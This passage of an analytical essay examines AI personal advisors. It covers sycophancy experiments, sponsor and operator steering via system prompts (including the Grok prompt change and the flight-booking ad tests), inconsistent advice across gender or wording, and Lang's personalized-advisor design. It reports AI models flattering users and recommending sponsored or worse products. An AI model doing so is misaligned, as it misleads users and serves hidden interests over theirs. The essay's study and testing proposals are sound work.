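For example, two users first guess +1 and −1, and an advisor's honest estimate is 0. If the advisor flatters each user by 1, it tells them +1 and −1. Users who expect this subtract the flattery and recover the 0. If they then move halfway towards 0, they end at +0.5 and −0.5, and the gap between them falls from 2 to 1. If the advisor flatters by 2 while they still expect 1, they subtract 1 and get back their own first guesses, so the gap stays at 2. The same happens if the advisor flatters by 1 and they expect no flattery.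 This matches the experiment, in which extra flattery cancelled the convergence and people who seldom used AI converged less.

In this model, flattery does no harm on average as long as people know how much to expect. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model in which even users who expect flattery learn less because of it. The advisor knows more than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests, which the paper calls the state. It aims to be accurate, but also to raise the user's *perceived* welfare, so it tilts its messages towards what the user would like to believe. Users who underestimate this incentive mistake the tilt for information. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less, because the advisor's messages respond less to the state.

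A simpler case with invented numbers shows why. Nadia wants to open a bakery. Half of plans like hers are strong, with a 60% chance of surviving three years, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Before asking anyone, she should put her chances at 40%. The advisor can tell whether her plan is strong or weak.

| | If the plan is strong | If the plan is weak | Nadia's chances after "promising" |
|---|---|---|---|
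| Candid advisor | "Promising" | "Risky" | 60% |
| Flattering advisor | "Promising" | "Promising" half the time, otherwise "risky" | 47% |

Out of 100 such plans, the flattering advisor calls 75 promising, of which 50 are strong and 25 weak. If Nadia knows its habits, she can work out that her chances are (50 × 60% + 25 × 20%) ÷ 75, or about 47%. She isn't fooled, but she still can't tell whether her plan is strong or weak, because the advisor calls both kinds "promising". If she would open the bakery only with at least an even chance of survival, she never opens it, even when the plan is strong. If 45% is enough for her, she opens it in all 75 cases, including the 25 weak ones.

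Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users get more informative and less tilted advice, which suggests that less-informed users, who most need candid advice, are the least likely to get it. The distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. They study politics, but if the same holds for personal advice, the user most at risk is someone who suspects her marriage is over but hopes it isn't.

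United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, in which a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into delusion. The results of all these models depend on their assumptions, and nobody has yet tested Egorov and Sonin's model on marriages or bakeries. Still, Nadia's case shows the limits of warning labels. A notice that the advisor tends to flatter would help users who take praise at face value, but none of them could learn from it whether their own plan was weak.

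### Which harm flattery is

Flattery fits better under manipulation than cruelty, because an advisor that would have backed the user whatever the facts were is indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense. Flattery is rarely cruel to the user, though it can encourage cruelty to someone else. If manipulation required intent, the GPT-4o update would probably not count, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there wanted the model to flatter users.

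Flattery also makes advice depend on who is asking, which shouldn't matter. In one of the imagined quarrels, a mother and her 16-year-old daughter are staying with the mother's sister. The sister, who is running late, asks the girl to make dinner and gets angry when she refuses. The mother then tells her sister that she is "delusional" if she thinks the girl is her personal chef. A tester could give an advisor the same facts twice, once from the mother and once from the sister, and check whether it tells each woman that she did nothing wrong and that the other overreacted.

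For a decision with no opposing party, such as whether to change careers, a tester can check for flattery by keeping the facts the same and reversing the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with standard opening messages, and the ordinary chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the user's message leaned toward the side it supported. Not all of this difference is flattery, because a leaning can be evidence of what someone values. Leaving out a serious risk that the advisor mentions to people who lean the other way would be harder to excuse.

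### Whether a standard may forbid what users want

A rule against flattery need not be paternalistic or conflict with Shklar's wish for adults to run their own lives. People rate flattering replies highly, but those ratings don't show that they want flattery. Participants in the quarrel experiments thought the flattering chatbot was objective, so as far as they knew, they were approving of an honest opinion that happened to favour them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement and dislike condemnation without wanting more flattery than they already get.

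A man nervous about giving a wedding speech may ask only for encouragement, and an advisor can give it because he knows it isn't a judgment of his speech. The standard only needs to forbid presenting agreement as judgment. That would restrict how companies use approval ratings but still let users ask for praise. There is less reason to allow encouragement on request when someone wants support against a sister, who would bear the consequences without having agreed to them.

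Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators require tests for flattery before release. Conlon and Schwardmann find no sign that the market is making flattery worse. Both could be right, because flattery may stay at its present level. OpenAI withdrew its update within days once the flattery was obvious, but users have little reason to complain about flattery they mistake for objectivity.

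A required test for flattery has to define how much agreement is too much, and majority opinion is a poor way to do that. Voters on an English-language forum might blame a daughter for leaving her parents' strict religion, or for staying in it. An advisor trained to match their verdicts would give bad advice to people whose position is right but unpopular. Testers can avoid this problem by giving the advisor the same story from each side and checking only that its verdicts are consistent. This also catches an advisor that blames the user in both versions, which a company might produce by training too hard against flattery.

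Even a consistent advisor could side with most of its users, because people tend to leave out the worst of what they did. The mother who asks about the dinner may not mention that she used the word "delusional". The advisor can't correct for what she leaves out, but it can point out that it has heard only one side and ask her what her sister would say.

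## Arbitrary influence: unchecked power and advice that varies without reason

An advisor that never flatters anyone can still give advice that depends on the wrong things. Suppose Omar asks where to put his pension. The advisor might recommend a fund because the fund's manager pays the company that runs the advisor. This is arbitrary influence, because the payment gives someone who doesn't have to answer to Omar power over his decision. Or the advisor might recommend one fund when he writes in English and another when he writes in Arabic, although nobody intended any difference. This is arbitrary variation, because the language changes the advice for no good reason. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other.

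### Power that doesn't have to answer to the user

Domination, Pettit's term for the power to interfere in someone's choices with impunity, comes in degrees. A company that faces lawsuits and competitors dominates its users less than one that faces neither.

Pettit, whom *Digital Domination* quotes, thinks freedom requires open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it". An advisor that never mentions the cheaper fund conceals a door, so its advice may count as interference even though Omar can ignore it. But Pettit limits unjust interference to more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices. A bias in the advice that nobody at the company knows about would therefore not count, though the company would still have the power to add one deliberately.

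Some interference is welcome. In Pettit's example, an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the alcohol. By the same reasoning, if a man asks an advisor not to help him text his ex-girlfriend after midnight, and he can cancel that rule, the advisor doesn't dominate him by refusing.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, applies this idea to AI systems in fields such as healthcare and public administration. Maas calls developers and deployers the "shapers" of a system and everyone who lives with the results the "affected". The shapers dominate because they make the decisions, the technology is too opaque for others to hold them to account, and wider social structures make it hard to challenge them. All three reasons apply to chatbots, although people choose to consult a chatbot and rarely choose the software their hospital uses.

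### Who could steer an advisor

| Who | How they could steer it | A tilt that users might miss (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Training and behaviour rules | The model speaks a little too well of the owner's other products |
| Operator | System prompt | A bank's chatbot favours the bank's own funds |
| Advertiser | Payments to the owner or operator | A dating service comes up when people ask about leaving a partner |
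| Government | Orders or threats to the owner or operator | The advisor discourages divorce in a country with a falling birth rate |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and then began publishing Grok's prompts. People noticed the change because the replies were off topic. A line in the prompt that made an advisor slightly more encouraging about divorce would affect only people who asked about divorce, and nothing in their conversations would look unusual.

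A mild suggestion in the system prompt can be enough to sway a model's advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged them to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but didn't require it. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%. In another test the sponsor was a predatory lender, and GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time.

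A shop can fairly have its assistant promote its goods, and customers expect that. But people who ask a general chatbot for help with a personal decision have no reason to expect that a sponsor is influencing its advice.

### When a random draw decides the advice

Steering is harmful only if people follow it. Three economists at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice that had a right answer. Participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six rounds. They then chose between two providers of the same index fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final balance, while the other charged 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests *x* units a round, the final balance is:

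(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so it can't affect which is better. At *x* = 50, the provider with the low purchase fee is better, because 48 × 0.91 is 43.7 and 44 × 0.97 is 42.7. At *x* = 100, the other provider is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The two are equal at about 67 units.

A random draw determined which provider the GPT-5 mini chatbot would promote. Some participants used a chatbot that was presented neutrally. Others used one that was presented as their bank's, and knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice. Other groups consulted human advisors, who each earned a commission if the investor chose the provider the draw had assigned to that advisor.

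| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better provider when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial advisor | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% chose the better provider. With the neutral chatbot, about 61% did, averaged over the two outcomes of the draw, which is no improvement on having no advisor. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better provider, without telling it to promote either, it was right 99% of the time, so an honest version could have helped nearly everyone.

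Good judgment did little to protect people from the chatbot's influence. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other provider.

The stakes were low, with average earnings of less than £5, and people might check more carefully before moving a real pension. The professional advisors were also a small group, so their results are less certain. But the experiment illustrates Pettit's idea well. People who received good advice were under the same power as those who received bad advice, because a different draw would have made the same chatbot give them bad advice.

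### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives an advisor's owner a lasting financial reason to steer users. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 for American adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's announcement of this figure, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), lists looking for a job among the goals people bring to ChatGPT, under the heading "Where decisions take shape". The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. By 21 October, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

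OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads carry a label and appear below the reply, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter what the chatbot writes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the chat and nominates suitable ads, separate from the system that generates the reply. The ads depend on the current conversation, not on past chats or memories (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*).

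If this account is accurate, advertisers have no direct control over ChatGPT's advice. But OpenAI set up the separation and could end it. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the company had already changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, and it now accepts some health and finance ads. On a republican view, users are still subject to OpenAI's unchecked power because it can withdraw its promise on its own, just as the slave in Pettit's example is still subject to a kind owner's power.

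Ads are also becoming harder to tell apart from advice. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an ad start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. The user has chosen to talk to a sales agent, but that agent is another chatbot in the same app and may seem as impartial as the regular assistant.

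### Testing for advice that changes without reason

Arbitrary variation is easier to measure than arbitrary influence, because a tester doesn't need to know what anyone at the company intended. The tester asks each question twice, changing one feature that should make no difference, and counts how often the recommendation changes.

Models choose their words partly at random, so some recommendations will change even when the question stays the same. The tester has to measure this variation first. Suppose she has 200 descriptions of people who are thinking of quitting their jobs and gets the following results (the numbers are invented).

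| Comparison | Recommendations that changed | From "quit" to "stay" | From "stay" to "quit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text, asked twice | 16 (8%) | 8 | 8 |
| "I am a man" replaced with "I am a woman" | 30 (15%) | 22 | 8 |

Without the identical pairs, she might attribute all 30 changes to gender. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If gender had no effect, they would split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 less than 2% of the time. Overall, 14 more of the 200 people (7%) would be told "stay" as women than as men.

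The 8% is a problem too. If a decision is close, either recommendation may be reasonable, but the advisor should tell the user that it is close. A firm "quit" on Monday and a firm "stay" on Tuesday would mislead the user on at least one of those days.

A tester can check the effect of wording by asking both "Should I leave her?" and "Should I stay with her?" An advisor that answers no to both is responding to the form of the question. To check for a bias towards inaction, she can describe the same two jobs twice, swapping which one the user already has. Changing jobs has drawbacks, so she should state them and keep them equal in both versions. She should also name the country when she translates a question, because the advisor could otherwise infer from the language which laws and customs apply.

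The hard part is deciding what should make no difference, which depends on the question. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone can afford a car, but it can matter in pension planning because women live longer on average. Wu and colleagues varied the traveller's apparent wealth through details such as occupation. The models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to well-off travellers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. Wealth is a poor reason for recommending that flight, because a rich traveller can more easily afford it but gets nothing extra for the money.

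### How financial advice depends on who asks

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, ran a changed-feature test on requests for spending and investing advice that they had asked 1,000 American adults to write. They then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's answers from age 22 until death.

For the gender test, the researchers took the 83% of requests that didn't mention the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share of savings that GPT-5.2 put into risky assets, mainly diversified share funds, by 0.54 percentage points. The share was another 0.92 points lower when a woman had written the request, whichever label it carried. About a third of the gap therefore came from the model's response to the label, and two-thirds from differences in what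 men and women wrote.

The effect of the label is small: half a percentage point, or $540 on savings of $100,000. The study does not settle whether this effect reflects a stereotype or a reasonable guess about how much risk the person would accept. Even if the guess is right on average, it will be wrong for many individuals, and the advisor could ask them instead.

The wording of requests had larger effects. In simulations with the same incomes and investment returns, requests from women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than requests from men. The gap was also about 4% between people with low and high financial literacy, and nearly 6% between people who had never asked an AI about money and those who had.

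The researchers also wrote a fuller request that set out all the person's circumstances and asked for advice to a professional standard. With this request, GPT-5.2 relied less on rules of thumb, and the share of recommended savings rates that were multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 15%. After losing a job, simulated people who followed the advice from ordinary requests cut their spending by about half, even though they had savings. Those who followed the advice from the fuller request cut their spending less and recovered more quickly.

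These differences are not wholly arbitrary, because a fuller request contains more information. But people who don't know what to mention get worse advice, and they are often the people who most need good advice. An advisor could reduce this gap by asking for missing facts before it recommends anything.

Even with the fuller request, the advice still let the mix of investments drift as share prices moved, instead of bringing it back towards a target. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated this inertia at about twice what earlier research had found among real investors. They suggest that the advice was mostly about where to put new savings, which leaves existing investments alone. An advisor on careers or relationships could have a similar bias if it answered only the question it was asked and never raised whether the user should reconsider an older choice.

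Despite these faults, the advice would improve most people's finances. A third of the people surveyed owned no shares, whereas more than 99% would own some at some point if they followed GPT-5.2's advice. Comparing the advisor only with an ideal one would miss this benefit.

### Why consistent advice is not enough

Even if a developer stopped gender, language and phrasing from changing any recommendation, the owner could still tell the advisor to promote the worse fund to everyone. The advisor would still pass the changed-feature test.

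*Digital Domination* discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated decisions could reduce domination. They say software has no will of its own, leaves less to an official's discretion and, unlike an official, doesn't become harsher when hungry. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they argue, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise, even a consistent algorithm may "simply transmit the will of its creators".

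A bias in the advice that millions of users receive is a separate worry, even if it is accidental. Choukhmane and colleagues worked out how patient a person would have to be to save as much as the models recommend. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight someone gives to next year's spending compared with this year's, which is normally below 1. The advice from GPT-5.2 implied a factor of 1.044 and that from Gemini 3 Flash 1.054, as if spending next year were worth 4 or 5% more than spending now. Both models recommended saving more than ordinary preferences would justify. The researchers suggest that this could help people who would otherwise save too little. But others would give up holidays or time with their children for money they never needed.

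Human advisors have biases too, but some of them cancel out. Suppose 1,000 marriage counsellors each lean towards or away from recommending separation, typically by 5 percentage points and independently of one another. Across all their clients, the typical net lean is 5 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.16 points. If one AI advisor with a 5-point lean replaced them, it would change about 50,000 recommendations on balance among a million clients, compared with about 1,600 for the counsellors.

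Real counsellors share a culture and often the same training, so their biases cancel out less neatly than this. If an AI system has the same bias with every user, testers can measure it once and the company can correct it for everyone. But users are unlikely to discover the bias by comparing advice with friends, who will have heard the same thing.

### What each remedy can fix

Disclosure, the usual answer to a conflict of interest, has done badly in experiments. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. On an ordinary search page that placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected from random choice. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned chatbot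 users in advance and labelled the titles "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop too small to rule out chance.

A sponsored novel may be as enjoyable as any other, so these readers did not necessarily make a mistake. The Bayreuth investors who chose the worse fund did make one, and knowing about the bank's interest didn't help them. A more specific warning might have worked better, since they didn't know which choice made the bank money.

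Users can sometimes defend themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. But people have to suspect bias before they think to make such a request, and a comparison table doesn't help much with personal decisions such as whether to forgive a friend.

A duty of loyalty goes further than disclosure because it requires an advisor to act in the client's interest, even when the advisor could earn more by doing otherwise. Greubel and colleagues describe how financial law already imposes versions of this duty. American investment advisers owe it to their clients. American brokers are subject to a separate rule that they cannot satisfy through disclosure alone, and the regulator has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products would break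 it. In the European Union, investment firms must act in the client's best interests whether or not they automate the advice. The EU rules cover recommendations of a particular fund but may not cover recommendations of a provider alone.

The researchers propose that firms should not recommend a product that leaves the client worse off in every circumstance than an equivalent one would, unless they can document a reason specific to that client. This rule wouldn't work for advice about whether to leave a marriage, because neither staying nor leaving is better in every circumstance. A regulator could still ban an advisor's owner from taking money that depends on what the user decides, such as a fee from a dating service for each user who leaves a partner. The regulator could enforce that ban without judging whether the user was right to leave.

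A duty of loyalty deals directly with arbitrary influence because users or regulators can enforce it. It does less about arbitrary variation, since a loyal advisor can still be inconsistent. It could also make an advisor too partisan. An advisor that helped the woman who wanted to wound her former partner would have been very loyal to her, so the duty has to exclude helping users be cruel to other people.

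Easy switching would make steering costly for companies, provided that users noticed the steering. In Salvi's experiments, only 22.3% of people with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim. Users of the neutral chatbot in Bayreuth rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one, a difference unlikely to send people to a competitor. Switching also achieves little if the alternatives lean the same way, as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did on saving.

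Leaving can also be hard. Someone who has confided in one advisor for a year loses that history unless they can take it with them. OpenAI lets people avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or, on the free plan, by accepting fewer messages a day. People who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a professional are the least able to pay for the higher plan.

Contestability comes closest to what Pettit calls "antipower", the ability to exercise some power in return over those who govern one's life. Maas argues that neither a more explainable system nor naive, voluntary participation in its design gives the people affected this power. An explanation of why the chatbot recommended a fund helps Omar little if nobody has to act on his objection.

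For AI advisors, contestability would require at least a public record of changes to the system prompt, outside access to run changed-feature tests on the live product, and a body that can order corrections. These measures would address both arbitrary influence and arbitrary variation. They could also bias the advice in new ways, because organised groups would press for advice that suits them, and a majority might want an advisor that discourages divorce.

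Individual users can't detect arbitrary differences in advice on their own. A woman whose AI advisor tells her to keep her job can't know whether it would have told a man in the same situation to quit. Finding such a pattern requires comparing hundreds of conversations, so a right to complain about one's own advice would be almost useless unless someone made that comparison.

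## Personalized advisors: should an advisor help people grow, or only avoid harming them?

An advisor could avoid all the harms described so far and still not help a woman who wants to drink less or a man who wants to be a more patient father. Benjamin Lang, the Oxford philosopher whose proposal Queloz criticised, wants advisors to help with such aims. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes how an advisor could learn who someone wants to become and advise them accordingly. Nobody has built this design, but chatbots with memory already have some of its parts.

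### Two models of one person

The main alternative to Lang's proposal is the generic advisor, which has a built-in creed, such as Father Justin, a chatbot that offers Catholic advice. Lang sees three problems with such systems. People have no reason to choose a Calvinist or utilitarian advisor unless they already partly accept its creed. Its general principles also give limited help to someone deciding on end-of-life care for a parent, because so much depends on that family's history. And if the user starts to doubt the creed, the advisor can only defend it, however long they have been using it.

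A personalized advisor would work in four steps:

1. An ordinary language model gathers information about the user from interviews and questionnaires, and perhaps from online behaviour or a fitness tracker. Lang prefers a mixture, because people can misjudge themselves and raw data is easy to misread.
2. From this information, the advisor builds a "digital duplicate" of the user as they are now and a model of their "aspirational self", the person they want to be.
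3. When the user asks a question, the advisor compares the two models and gives the reply it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them.
4. The advisor revises both models as the user changes.

In Lang's example, a traveller asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advice will lean towards declining if she wants to be a strict vegetarian, but may not if she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she eats. A person's aspirations also include limits on how to achieve them. For example, someone may want to lose 20 pounds by Christmas without wanting to do it in a month by any means necessary.

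This advisor would tell people what they would say to themselves if they were more like the person they wished to be, and would never tell them what is right. In theory, that keeps the company's moral opinions out of the advice, but a user with terrible aims would get help with those aims. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist and offers several replies. Developers could accept the risk or exclude values outside present-day moral debate, but he prefers the reply that bad values tend not to survive close examination.

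He offers no evidence for that, and the second reply has a large gap. A father may aspire to have children who are afraid to disobey him, and in many places his view of discipline is well within ordinary debate. So a rule against cruelty has to override the father's aspirations, even when they are sincere.

### The vegetarian who disowns her old aim

Suppose the traveller told her advisor two years ago that she wanted to give up meat for good, but she has since lapsed. When the advisor brings up her old aim, she replies that this isn't the person she wants to be. Lang gives three possible explanations.

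| Explanation | What she might say | What the advisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's models were wrong | "I never wanted to be a vegetarian" | Correct the models |
| Her values have changed | "I no longer think it's wrong to eat meat" | Update the models |
| She still has the aim but is making excuses, or doesn't know her own mind | Either of the above | Keep the aim and help her notice the conflict |

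Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor" by holding her to the values she started with, which may trap her in a life she has outgrown. It can also "chase the horizon" by accepting whatever she says today, but then it helps her give up whenever an aim becomes hard.

Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of akrasia, or weakness of will, to separate excuses from real changes. Some conflicts are only practical. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but can value both. The vegetarian's conflict is between two viewpoints. From the one she endorses on reflection, the taste of meat isn't a reason to eat it at all. From the other it is, and she sometimes acts on that one. She can't settle the conflict by weighing reasons, because what counts as a reason depends on which viewpoint she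 takes.

Lang thinks the advisor should support the viewpoint that the person endorses on reflection, unless there is evidence that the other one is becoming her own. Her feelings are part of that evidence. If eating meat makes her feel that she has betrayed herself, she is probably making excuses. If vegetarianism now feels foreign to her, her values have probably changed.

Lang admits that guilt can mislead, and cites Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. An advisor that took Huck's guilt as a sign of weakness would encourage him to turn Jim in. Lang treats the case as a reason for caution, but the problem may be more serious. People often feel guiltiest about abandoning values that someone with power over them instilled, as when a daughter leaves her parents' strict religion. Guilt is then a poor guide for the people Shklar most wanted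 to protect.

### Co-reasoning and the burden of proof

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the advisor contributes its records and analysis while the user contributes experience and self-knowledge. He wants it to have more authority than a flatterer and less than someone who decides for the user. It follows at least three norms:

- **Consistency.** If the user held a value last month, the advisor expects them to hold it now unless something has changed.
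- **Justification.** The user explains why the advisor should believe that their values have changed, without having to defend the new values themselves. The advisor has to explain its doubts too, and its explanation must match how it actually reached them.
- **Burden of proof.** The more abrupt, significant and poorly explained a change is, the more evidence the advisor asks for.

The advisor might ask the vegetarian how she felt when it reminded her of the aim, and whether she had ever met an aim she first found too demanding. It doesn't forbid her anything, but if her answers don't settle the matter, it waits until it learns more rather than update its models of her "without dialectical support".

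This last feature is the hardest to defend. Lang says the advisor's judgments need to be reliable but not perfect, yet an advisor can reject a real change or accept an excuse, and reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. Suppose 100 users disown an old aim, and 70 of them have really changed while 30 are making excuses (the numbers are invented). A strict advisor that accepts 60% of the real changes and 10% of the excuses would wrongly hold 28 people to their old values and accept 3 excuses. A lenient one that accepts 90% of the real changes and 60% of the excuses would wrongly hold 7 people to their old values and accept 18 excuses. Whoever sets the burden of proof decides which mistake matters more, and in a commercial product that would be the company.

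If the first aim is to prevent the worst harms, the lenient advisor is usually better. Someone who gives up vegetarianism too easily can take it up again. But a woman who decides overnight to leave a controlling husband has made an abrupt and significant change that she may not yet be able to explain. The strict advisor would demand the most justification from her when she most needs help. Lang allows for transformative experiences, but the woman would still have to convince the advisor that she has had one.

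A milder version of his rule would let the advisor ask for her reasons once and then accept her answer. People who want a stricter advisor could request one for a particular aim, like the man who asked not to get help texting his ex-girlfriend after midnight. They could cancel the arrangement when they liked.

### An argument with someone who remembers everything

In a reply in the same journal, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) argues that Lang's proposal overlooks unequal power, both between the user and the advisor and between the user and whoever controls it. Although the norms of co-reasoning sound even-handed, a norm of consistency favours whichever side keeps the records, since the advisor can cite "132 prior occasions" while the user may struggle to remember three.

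Lang's comparison with thirty close friends has another weakness, because people don't consult an advisor at random moments. Suppose a wife opens the app only after she and her husband have quarrelled. After two years, the advisor has 132 conversations in which she wanted to leave him and none from the good weekends. If she then says that she loves her husband and wants to stay, the advisor could reply, consistently with its records, that this is out of character. Her friends would know better, because they have also seen the couple at dinner. An advisor with perfect recall can still have a badly skewed sample, so it should present its count as a record of what she told it and treat her account of the rest of the marriage as new evidence.

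Queloz also worries that personalization can turn injustice into a self-improvement task, and he proposes three constraints on personalized advisors. First, non-domination must take priority over any benefit to the user's growth. Second, the public must be able to challenge the norms the advisor follows. Third, designers must recognise that some civic burdens are "non-personalizable", which presumably means that an advisor may not treat what citizens owe one another as a matter of individual taste.

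Lang accepts the first constraint and supports the second, with reservations about how much "democratic control" Queloz has in mind. He rejects the third because an advisor that pushed Shklar's beliefs on its users would no longer be personalized.

The constraints he accepts would already change his design substantially. Putting non-domination first means giving up some helpfulness when the two conflict. For instance, a developer might have to keep the two models on the user's device, where the company can't access them, even if a larger system on the company's servers gave better advice. The public could also challenge the theory that the advisor uses to tell excuses from real changes.

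Lang concedes that this theory comes from outside the user. He compares such commitments to what Wittgenstein called hinge propositions, which people must exempt from doubt to have an intelligible conversation. The comparison is convincing for basic logic, but philosophers disagree about weakness of will, and Lang himself invites work on alternatives to Callard's theory in his first paper. He suggests that companies could disclose the theory by advertising a "Callardian" advisor and explaining the term in plain language. Disclosure would help people choose between advisors, but few users could tell from the label that their guilt would count as evidence against them.

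### Whether the data can come from the user alone

Lang's main defence against outside control is that, once paired with a user, the advisor would have "a single intake valve" and take in only what the user says or supplies. He allows one exception, the influence of the background theories.

Today's products have other inputs, including the operator's system prompt and connected apps such as Gmail, through which ChatGPT can learn about a user from emails that other people wrote. The company can also replace the underlying model, and the new model would interpret the user's stored history differently.

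Even if a company closed all of these, the advisor would still be built on an ordinary language model, and Lang's first paper acknowledges that training embeds values in such models. These values matter because the user describes only parts of an aspirational self and the model has to fill in the rest. If a man says he wants to be more responsible with money, the model has to work out what a responsible version of him would do. An advisor built on GPT-5.2 could present that model's bias towards saving as his own better judgment, and he would find it harder to recognise than if it came as the company's advice.

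The same point weakens Lang's suggestion, for which he cites Koralus, that many personal advisors would be less dangerous than one centralised system. A million advisors that run on the same model can share its biases even if their users have told them entirely different things.

Lang's design would also produce unusually sensitive data. It would record how each user falls short of the person they wish to be, and a company selling diets, courses or cosmetic surgery would pay well for that information. OpenAI says it doesn't use memories to choose ads, but it could change that rule. Health and beliefs are among the most important subjects for a model of someone's aspirations, and Claude's memory leaves them out by default.

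Commercial products also tend to follow what users currently want. Users can delete ChatGPT's memories if they dislike them, which protects them from advice based on who they used to be. But this leaves little room for Lang's constructive friction, and people rate flattering replies more highly than critical ones. Lang assumes that companies would sell personalized advisors in a competitive market. An advisor that demanded explanations from users could easily lose them to one that didn't, unless people chose to pay for those demands, as they do with personal trainers.

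### An underpaid worker asks how to become more resilient

Suppose Teresa works in a care home. She tells her advisor that she is exhausted and has started snapping at the residents, and asks how to become more resilient. Her employer pays her $16 an hour for 36 hours a week, but she works 44, because she has to finish her notes after each shift.

An advisor that followed Lang's four steps crudely would compare the tired, irritable Teresa with the calm and dependable carer she wants to be. It might suggest a fixed bedtime, a breathing exercise before each shift and a way to stop thinking about work on the bus home. This could be good advice, and it could work, but it would only help her cope with working eight hours a week without pay.

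Queloz worries about this outcome. *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* warns that personalization may stabilise domination by turning structural injustice into an individual challenge. In a passage that Lang quotes, Queloz describes political matters becoming problems for "self-improvement, therapy, or private prudence". An advisor that followed his constraints would look at Teresa's working conditions as well as her temperament. It would ask who sets her hours, whether her colleagues also stay late, and what she thinks would happen if she complained.

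Working out her hourly pay would be enough to change the conversation. She earns $576 for a 44-hour week, or $13.09 an hour. If the legal minimum where she lives is $15 for every hour worked, her employer owes her at least another $84 a week.

Lang replies that personalization doesn't inherently favour a depoliticized outlook, because the outcome depends on what the user values. Someone whose highest aim is non-attachment may see oppression as a psychological obstacle, while someone with strong political convictions could use co-reasoning to understand politics better. If Teresa had told her advisor that she cared about fairness at work, it would have reason to bring up her pay. Even if she hadn't, a competent co-reasoner would probably ask why she was so tired and find out about the unpaid hours.

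That answers part of the objection. But Teresa has already described her problem as a lack of resilience, and an advisor that takes its aims from her starts with that description. People who have lived with an unfair arrangement for years may no longer see it as unfair, so the values they report won't reflect it. The effect also depends on how many people ask. If 10,000 care workers each ask privately how to cope, and each gets sensible advice about sleep, none of them learns that the others have the same employer or the same unpaid hours. Only the company that runs the advisor could see the pattern.

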